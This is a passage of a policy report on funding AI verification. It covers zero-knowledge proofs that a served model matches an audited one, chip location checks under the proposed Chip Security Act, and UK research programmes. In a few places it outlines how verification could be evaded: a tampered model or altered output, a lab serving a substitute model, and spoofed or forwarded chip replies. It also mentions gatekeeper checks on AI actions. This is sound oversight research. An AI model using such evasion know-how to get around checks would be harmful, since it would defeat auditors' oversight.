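The signatories do not agree on what to build. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says he does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. If a government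 granted the request, it would therefore still have to decide which claims the tools should check.

### What the labs have contributed since

No lab appears to have announced a budget for AI verification since July. The large sums labs have announced are for other things. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Boston 25 News). The company was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so 5% would have been almost $50 billion, about 2,500 times Milton's upper estimate of all spending on AI verification. The fund could support verification, but the only example Anthropic has given of its purpose is helping workers displaced by AI.

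The labs have mostly given staff time and computing power. OpenAI paid for the AI credits used in METR's inquiry, an Anthropic employee co-wrote the DiFR paper, and Anthropic has built two systems for checking which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes one of these systems but doesn't give a cost or headcount. Amodo and Lucid most need a lab's permission to install equipment in a large data centre and attack it, and none of these contributions includes that.

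### Provable inference

Provable inference means showing that a particular output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic chose it in April 2026 as one of two "moonshot" security projects. The company postponed the first deadline from May to the end of September so the same people could work on more basic security first.

In October, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic. A signature stops matching if anyone later changes the text. The signatures have already exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

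A lab has its own reasons to want provable inference. By June, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its software, so an intruder who could alter Claude's output on its way to an engineer might insert a back door. The same intruder might replace the model with a sabotaged copy. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic makes a related case for running models inside protected hardware to secure both the model weights and users' data.

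An outside auditor would use provable inference differently, to check that the public service runs the same model the auditor tested. Suppose an auditor tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the lab publishes a fingerprint of the weights it submitted. Later, the auditor sends ordinary requests through the public service and asks for evidence that each reply came from weights with that fingerprint. If the lab has released a different model, the check fails.

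Signatures alone would not convince such an auditor, because the lab holds the signing key. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the verifier wants to detect. In October, Anthropic renamed the project "inference verification" because it considered "provable" too narrow for the several ways it can protect its token stream. That makes sense for internal security, where Anthropic trusts its own keys, but the choice of method matters a great deal to an outsider.

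### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The verifier does not have to trust the lab, a chipmaker or a sealed server, or have a copy of the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three parts that recur in proofs about neural networks.

The prover begins with a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes a large set of numbers, such as the model's weights. The prover can later reveal selected facts about those numbers, and the verifier can check them against the fingerprint.

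The second part, *sumcheck*, handles the multiplication and addition that make up most of a model's work. Suppose the prover claims that four committed numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17:

1. The prover sends a subtotal for each pair, 8 and 9. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number r, say 10. The prover multiplies the first pair by 1 − r and the second by r, then adds them together. This gives (−9×3 + 10×2, −9×5 + 10×7), or (−7, 25).
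3. The verifier does the same to the subtotals, which gives −9×8 + 10×9 = 18. The new pair must also add up to 18, and it does.
4. Another round reduces −7 and 25 to a single number, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

A prover that gave a false total would also have to give a false subtotal. Its subtotals would then match the true numbers for at most one value of r. For any other value, it would have to give false subtotals again in the next round, and so on until its last number contradicted the commitment. Real systems choose r from a very large range, about 2¹²⁴ values in one recent design, so a false total is extremely unlikely to go undetected. Each round halves the list, so a billion numbers take only 30 rounds.

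The third part, a *lookup*, handles operations that are hard to express as sums. The prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs.

These steps make a proof easy to check but do not hide everything, so a zero-knowledge system also has to mask what it reveals. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system without masking and calculates that its proofs would give away a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses. The system is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public.

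### What a proof costs now

Proving a computation takes far more computing resources than running it. AI chips are fast because they work with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one small fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only if the prover processes the model one layer at a time.

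Proving times have nevertheless fallen quickly. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, or about 51 seconds a token.

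| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Proof size | Cost relative to ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens a second | under 0.2 MB | not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 110 tokens a second | 19 MB | about 70 to 95 times |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens a second | 141 MB | 41 to 50 times |
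| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens a second | 5 to 8 MB | not given |

The systems ran on different chips, and the last column uses different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with the time a widely used program takes to read a prompt, while Solberg compared Sable with its own inference software. A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Attestable reported its own speed and has not published its code. Investors led by Altimeter Capital and TLV Partners invested $20 million in the company in August, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, so private investors are already funding this part of verification.

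Few customers would pay 70 times the normal price to have every answer proved, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample. As with Amodo's recomputation, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a lab that uses the wrong model for 1% of its requests. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce 300 proofs, each covering 1,024 tokens, in about 47 minutes. The lab would again have to commit to its records before learning which replies the auditor wanted.

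### The model in the proof and the model in service

The main obstacle to spot checks of this kind is now the model's arithmetic rather than cost. FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while labs serve models that use floating-point arithmetic, with the rounding differences that also cause problems for Amodo. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

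Even at the lower rate, an honest lab would almost always fail a check that required every token of a long answer to match. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match all the way through less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

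A lab could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers, but the model would lose some quality. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions and does 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. However, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models came within two percentage points of the originals on two common tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Customers might accept the lower quality for sensitive work, but a lab competing to have the best model probably would not.

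The alternative is to tolerate small differences. Song's design leaves the lab's software unchanged, records its intermediate results, and checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing a limited rounding error in each. In its default setting, a lab could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work the proof requires by about 6.6. The default would catch a lab that sent a request to a much cheaper model, which is the fraud Song has in mind, but it is far too lenient to stop a government that wants to evade a treaty.

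FlashProve has other limits. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and its default proof covers a single token of the reply. Anthropic also tested proofs that cover every token and found no measurable loss of speed. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof might leak information. The auditor must also get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the lab, because the lab could supply the fingerprint of the substitute model instead.

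The security argument is unusually thorough because the team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Those guarantees do not automatically extend to the faster software people would use in practice. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

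Proofs of training are further behind. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. If the same ratio held for a full training run, proving one step in 10,000 would add 10% to the computing time, and the lab would also have to store enough data to reconstruct any step the verifier chose.

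A perfect proof of inference would also reveal nothing about what the lab's other chips were doing. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic believes such proofs could "contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. That description is fair, because a regulator could use the proofs to confirm that a lab serves only approved models but would need taps, power meters or inspections to detect secret training of a new one.

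### Why labs should pay but not decide

Lab employees want governments to help manage a risk that the labs themselves are creating. It is reasonable to expect a company to pay for checks on its own dangerous activity, as a chemical plant pays to monitor its chimneys. Labs can also afford these checks far more easily than the charities that have funded most of the field so far.

The labs also have data and knowledge that are hard to buy. A lab could provide power recordings from thousands of chips running real training and inference, whereas Kimpson had one chip to monitor. A lab's engineers could also say which disguises would be practical. Only the labs know whether their production software could tolerate reproducible arithmetic or regular memory wipes.

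But a lab that controls the money can steer research towards claims it is happy to prove. Both of Anthropic's projects connect a reply to a model, which reassures customers and protects the company from intruders. A method for proving that a cluster is not being used for training would be more useful for a slowdown but much less useful for sales. Anthropic can be sincere and still have more reason to finish the first kind of tool than the second.

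Who controls a project also affects how demanding its tests are. Anthropic sets the goals in its roadmap, decides whether it has met them, and publishes a redacted version. It reported that it had "broadly achieved" the other moonshot project, a prototype of a highly secure research environment, though it said it had put little effort into the corresponding physical security. The disclosure is commendable, but an outside funder might have withheld the final payment because of that gap.

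### Separating the money from the decisions

**A pooled fund** is probably the quickest arrangement. Labs would pay in several years' contributions at once, and an independent board would choose which claims to verify, who builds the tools and who red-teams them, so that no lab could punish a critical report by cancelling the next grant. In a small precedent from mathematics, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are providing $15 million in money and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Labs can support that work more easily than AI verification, because checking a published proof exposes no secrets and cannot stop a lab from training its next model. A voluntary fund would also let any lab benefit without contributing.

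**A levy** would make every lab pay. A charge of 0.1% on the hardware in a $10 billion data centre would raise $10 million, a third of the cost of the prototype programme proposed by the Institute for Progress. The government would need a new law to collect it, and would have to prevent the industry from influencing how the agency spent it. Labs might build data centres in countries without the levy, though few would find that worthwhile at 0.1%.

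**Hardware in kind** would help because researchers often cannot buy new chips even when they have cash, since labs and cloud companies already have long queues of orders. Cloud credits would help researchers working on cryptographic proofs, but not those building taps, who cannot open a rented machine to look for a hidden cable. The lab should give them the rack or let the red team physically control it. The US consortium proposed by the Institute for Progress would be one way to share such equipment.

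**Auditors who refuse lab money** are the most clearly independent, but they still depend on the lab for access, and sometimes for computing, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry. They also need other funding, most obviously from philanthropy, but some of the field's largest donors have invested in Anthropic.

A combination would probably work best, with labs providing hardware and engineers' time directly, and cash through a fund or levy whose board they do not control. Red teams need the most protection, because a lab has the most to lose from what they find.

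### Competition law

Labs that cooperate on a slowdown risk accusations of running a cartel. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 urging companies to slow frontier development, and that other major developers supported it. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

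Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different activities. An agreement to release fewer or weaker products restricts competition directly, even if its purpose is safety. Paying jointly for research carries much less antitrust risk. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of a project face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust suit.

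Using the tools would be more delicate than developing them, because a system that reported each lab's training runs to its rivals would reveal commercially valuable information and could make it easier for labs to coordinate prices or release dates. An independent body could instead hold the data and disclose only whether each lab had complied. With zero-knowledge proofs, even that body could check compliance without seeing the data.

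A legal order to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. This gives them another reason to ask the US government for help. A full exemption from competition law may be harder to get. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that approved joint spending on verification research could be enough for the labs to start a pooled fund.

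### The White House accord

The US government has so far obtained a promise of audits. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that, under a September agreement with the White House, AI companies are supposed to have internal controls, an independent external auditor and an oversight committee. The agreement is "morally binding", which suggests nobody could enforce it in court.

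Good auditors could still find, for example, that a lab had skipped a safety test, ignored a warning from its staff or given too many people access to its models. But such an audit is not yet verification, because it relies on the company's records, its employees and the access it chooses to give. A cheating company could falsify the records and coach the employees.

Financial auditors face a similar problem, which they sometimes solve by asking a company's bank to confirm its balance. No outside party can confirm as reliably what a lab has computed. A cloud provider's bills may show how many chips a lab rented, but not whether the lab used them to train a model, and a lab that owns its chips may have no such bills. A lab's auditor would need its own evidence, such as hashes from taps that the lab cannot alter, or proofs for replies that the auditor picked at random.

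The auditors could begin by checking whether the public service is using the model that passed its safety evaluation, since that is the easiest claim to check. This would give them experience with verification tools and give labs a reason to maintain software like FlashProve. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. On 15 December 2026, it is due to publish a proposal for how governments can support such evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

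## Chip location checks: when export rules create the buyer

AI labs mostly contribute to verification by choice, but chipmakers may soon have to pay for one simple form of it. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the rules by buying chips in other countries and moving them to China. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring exporters of AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted the chips. Such a rule would make verification a condition of selling the chips, which a grant cannot do.

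### Timing a reply

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. In that time light covers about 1,500 km in a vacuum, or about 1,000 km in optical fibre, where it is roughly a third slower. The larger figure is safer to use, because a smuggler could send the reply over a microwave link, where signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

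Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in southern Malaysia, and the server that checks their location is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need about 13 milliseconds to answer. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

A smuggler could put a computer in Singapore to receive the random number and forward it to a chip in China, but the chip's signed reply would still have to travel back. Cheating can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away. If the smuggler held the reply until 100 milliseconds had passed, the chip could be anywhere within 15,000 km. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that such a wide range could alert regulators. But some honest data centres have slow connections, so investigators would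 also follow false leads.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than delay-based checks but less secure. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory think-tank paper, GPS is accurate to within about 3 to 100 metres, but someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. The paper gives the accuracy of delay-based checks as about 10 to 1,000 km, which is usually enough to tell one country from another, but not near a border. For a data centre 150 km from China, a server beside it would need a reply in under 1 millisecond, which leaves the chip very little time to calculate its signature.

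As with remote attestation, anyone who copied the chip's key could cheat. They could have a machine in Singapore respond for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip in a shipping crate cannot respond, and a missing response might mean smuggling, storage or a broken connection.

Confirming a chip's location also does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would all pass the check. The US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

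Physical inspections can find missing chips, but smugglers prepare for them. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege one group used replica servers to fool inspectors. The prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. Location checks that time a chip's signed reply to a random number would make this trick harder, because a replica cannot produce the signature.

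*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining the two, using timed replies for most chips and inspections to follow up leads. It expects the combination to help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the method's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

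Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip measures had changed very little.

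The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country the department names. The requirement would apply to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and to others that sell or move them, but not to TSMC, which only manufactures them.

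Commerce could accept any of four kinds of mechanism, and could vary them by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements, from a US company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to a trusted server;
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

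These vary widely in strength. A company's statement that it still has its chips is hardly verification if the company may be lying, though the text requires US companies to show that they keep the chips under secure control. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give a cheating company time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations.

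The timetable would run as follows if the act became law in late December 2026:

| Deadline | Commerce Department's task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and begin requiring mechanisms | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed | December 2028 |
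| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | December 2030 |

The original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. The bill has also become weaker. The version the committee passed in March said the final rule must require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, but the June version says only that it "may" do so. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much and enough foreign chips were available without such requirements, though it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

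### Nvidia's software becomes compulsory for some

Nvidia already has a product that does part of this. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that in December 2025 the company disclosed software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Data-centre operators install it themselves and can also use it to monitor faults, temperatures and power use. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

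Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By early November it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that participation remained voluntary for everyone else.

On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software at their data centres outside the United States. The companies would use it to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. Other customers can still decline the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

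It is unclear how strict the new requirement will be. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that there is no start date, and that the number of chips covered does not show how well the software detects diversion. The software runs on three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newest, so evidence is weaker for the H100 and H200, which belong to the oldest.

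Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it earns as much from a chip that a customer later smuggles as from any other. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers that time and record the replies. An independent company such as Lucid, which already sells location checks, could then offer something that Nvidia's free software does not.

### G42's framework in Abu Dhabi

A customer can also offer verification, hoping to keep its access to chips. In February 2026 the Emirati AI company G42 said it intended to develop and implement an "enhanced assurance framework" for the advanced American chips in its data centres. A few months earlier, the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the United Arab Emirates, and G42 was one of the approved buyers.

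Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the plan to a House committee. He said the framework would combine cryptographic tracking of chips with checks on who was using them, Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. According to Helberg, it would give American policymakers a shared picture of G42's clusters, with "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using them improperly. He called it a pilot for a model that other large companies could adopt voluntarily.

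If the framework works as described, it would cover the remote users that a location check misses. That would be a considerable advance but a difficult one, because a customer can rent chips through a shell company. When Helberg praised the framework in February, it was still a plan. The announcement is not evidence that G42 had installed anything, and Combs gives no number of chips or completion date. Nvidia's November requirement could also bring its location software into G42's data centres, if Nvidia counts G42 among the specialist cloud companies.

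"Voluntary" also overstates how free G42 is to choose. G42 needs American chips, the US government decides whether it can have them, and US officials had long worried about Chinese access to technology in the Emirates. G42 therefore has a strong commercial reason to pay for verification, even without a law requiring it.

### Who pays when proof is a condition of sale

The government's share of the cost would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the Commerce Department $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate does not include a network of servers.

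The estimate leaves out what companies would spend to meet the conditions of an export licence. Nobody has a right to a licence, so the budget office does not count those conditions as a mandate on the private sector. It counts only the cost to unlicensed companies of answering the department's requests for information, and it expects that cost to be below the reporting threshold of $214 million.

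IAPS estimated in its paper that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was that it would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the highest figure is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of 2025. Inspections, software maintenance and investigating false alarms would add to the cost.

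Nvidia would probably pay for most of the software and recover the money through chip prices. Data-centre operators would pay the staff who install it and deal with auditors. Both can treat this as a cost of doing business, because the alternative is losing the sale. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* presents this as an advantage of conditional licences, which it says could improve security without additional government spending. The government would probably still have to spend a little, given the budget office's figure of ten employees.

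Licences could also reward good verification. Under the June text, Commerce is to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should be allowed into more countries. If they were, a chipmaker would have a reason to exceed the legal minimum, because it could sell more chips.

This route is faster than grants partly because it starts with the company that controls the product. A foundation that pays for a prototype still has to persuade a chipmaker to adopt it, whereas Nvidia had its own engineers, keys and customers. Nvidia went from disclosing an optional tool to covering more than 100,000 chips in about a year, and it announced the compulsory version before Congress had passed a law requiring it. Its chief executive was due to answer senators' questions about smuggling three days after the announcement, so the threat of a law may have been enough to make the company act.

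Location checks were also a much easier task than most that donors have funded, because they can use features already in the chips. James Petrie, who co-wrote the engineering report on flexHEGs, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary encryption key is already embedded in its processors. Sealing a chip against a hostile government, or proving that it has not trained a model, would take years of research even if a law required it.

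The act would do little to pay for that research. It limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Later reports would have to identify useful research and estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, which would require a red team. But the budget office's $12 million is for the department's staff, so someone else would have to fund the experiments.

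### Is it feasible, and is it worth the cost?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation. But the software now running on more than 100,000 chips makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

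Industry has a better argument when it questions whether the checks are worth their cost. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. Honest customers would bear some of those costs while smugglers looked for ways around the check. In October Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. CSET agrees that nobody knows the exact volume. The sums in the prosecutors' case are large enough to justify a few million dollars a year for servers, but not frequent inspections of every data centre abroad.

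### Back doors and shut-off switches

Customers also fear that a chip that reports to an American server might let someone spy on it or switch it off. Critics compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave US law enforcement a built-in way to read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that a location check doesn't need that kind of access to the user's data. It adds that companies would hold the location records and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

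That reply is right about encryption but understates the risk from the records. The June text would let Commerce keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Besides location, Fleet Intelligence records power use, memory activity and traffic between chips. Kimpson's experiment at Amodo showed that detailed power readings can distinguish training from inference. Nvidia's data may be too coarse for that, but a foreign government could reasonably worry about what it reveals.

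The fear of a shut-off switch has less basis in the bill, which does not direct Commerce to require one or any physical change to the hardware. Nvidia says its chips have no remote kill switch and its software can only read data. It has published the installed program's code so that customers can check.

Still, a customer buying chips to use for five years has to think about future laws. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027, under which each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. IAPS's paper also describes a possible later step, which is to disable or slow chips whose location nobody can confirm. Supporters who want location checks accepted abroad would do better to keep them separate from these proposals.

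### Export control and mutual trust

China has already objected to chip location checks. Its cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia firmly denies. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need* (2026) links China's general scepticism about Western verification tools to US lawmakers' 2025 proposals to track chips and disable them remotely. Few people in China already work on treaty verification, and the subject becomes harder to take up if officials there associate it with American sanctions.

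Allies may have doubts too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If they did not, some buyers would turn to Chinese chips, which would not respond to location checks from American servers.

The act is one-sided by design. It would exempt chips inside the United States, so an American lab would not have to prove anything to a Chinese verifier. An agreement between the two countries would need checks in both directions. Each government could run its own servers and choose its own random numbers, and because signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time would limit how far away the responding machine could be. But the keys come from the chipmaker, so China would have the same worry as with attestation. An American lab with copies of Nvidia's keys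 could move chips to a secret site while another machine answered for them.

Rehman argues that the register of exported chips should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The register would give inspectors a list of chips to account for, which would help them detect undeclared compute. However, it would leave out chips in the United States and chips made in China. It could help the United States find an undeclared data centre in a third country, but it would not help China find undeclared sites in the United States.

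## Britain: public research programmes and the case for a verification team

Britain cannot make verification a condition of selling AI chips, as the United States may soon do, because it does not control the supply of advanced chips. But it has public money for AI research and a government institute, AISI, that the leading labs already work with. In August 2026 Milton proposed that AISI start a verification team. Several British programmes have similar-sounding aims, but almost none of their money is meant for helping rivals check each other.

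### ARIA's two programmes

ARIA, which commissioned the flexHEG reports, has two relevant programmes with a combined budget of about £109 million. The larger, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, began in mid-2024. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would build political agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposed actions before allowing them.

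In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann says that international agreement on gatekeepers has since become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected. ARIA has therefore moved £18 million from training specialised models to software that helps AI agents write programs and prove them correct, starting with cybersecurity.

A proof that a program is correct could help with parts of a verification system, although it does not show that a rival's data centre is running that program. For instance, both governments would need to trust the software on a recomputation server, and a proof that each could check would be better than a supplier's word. Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which held up against red teams after its developers had proved it correct. One strand of the programme also covers how a regulator could check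 a safety certificate without seeing private information, and be sure that it belongs to the system in use. That is close to AI verification, but it is one concern among several and has no budget of its own.

The other programme has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal securely with agents they do not trust, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026). For example, two companies' agents might negotiate a contract without revealing the price each company would accept. Agents will compete in an "Arena" with an initial prize pool of £8 million, and red teams can enter solely to make other agents break their security rules. A similar contest for verification equipment would be harder to run, because the attackers would need physical access to the equipment.

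The most relevant part is research into sensors and other hardware that resist tampering. ARIA planned one research centre for this area, with a grant of £2 million to £3 million, and perhaps some smaller projects at £100,000 to £300,000 each. Better sensors would help Lucid, whose power readings an attacker could falsify. But the centre would get at most 6% of the programme's budget, and ARIA did not ask for work on AI data centres.

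ARIA has people who know the subject. Ammann has worked on hardware guarantees and on safety claims between parties that do not trust each other. Dalrymple, who developed the flexHEG concept, ran Safeguarded AI before Ammann and now advises it. However, Safeguarded AI ends in 2027, and by May 2026 only its applications budget had money left to allocate. ARIA would probably need a new programme, or a joint one with AISI, to fund verification on a significant scale.

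### AISI's present work

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is about eight times what its American counterpart gets. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million for testing models, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

AISI does not appear to have started a verification team. It mostly studies what advanced models can do and how to make them safer, and its closest work to verification is the confidential-computing demonstration with OpenMined and Anthropic. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders said in a letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November, that labs set their own limits on acceptable danger and outsiders often cannot check whether the labs keep to them. AISI is preparing draft voluntary standards on monitoring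 advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

The UK government's work on protecting data centres from thieves may incidentally pay for part of a verification system. In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the government asks to hear from specialists in cryptography, verification and confidential computing, and from makers of "cross-domain solutions", which control the data passing between a secret network and a less secret one. A recomputation server needs similar equipment.

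It could also buy a pilot instead of giving a grant. The October package included £60 million for a scheme that commissions research and development in health care and in AI "security, assurance and safe adoption". A verification pilot could plausibly qualify, although the Treasury did not mention one.

### What Milton proposes

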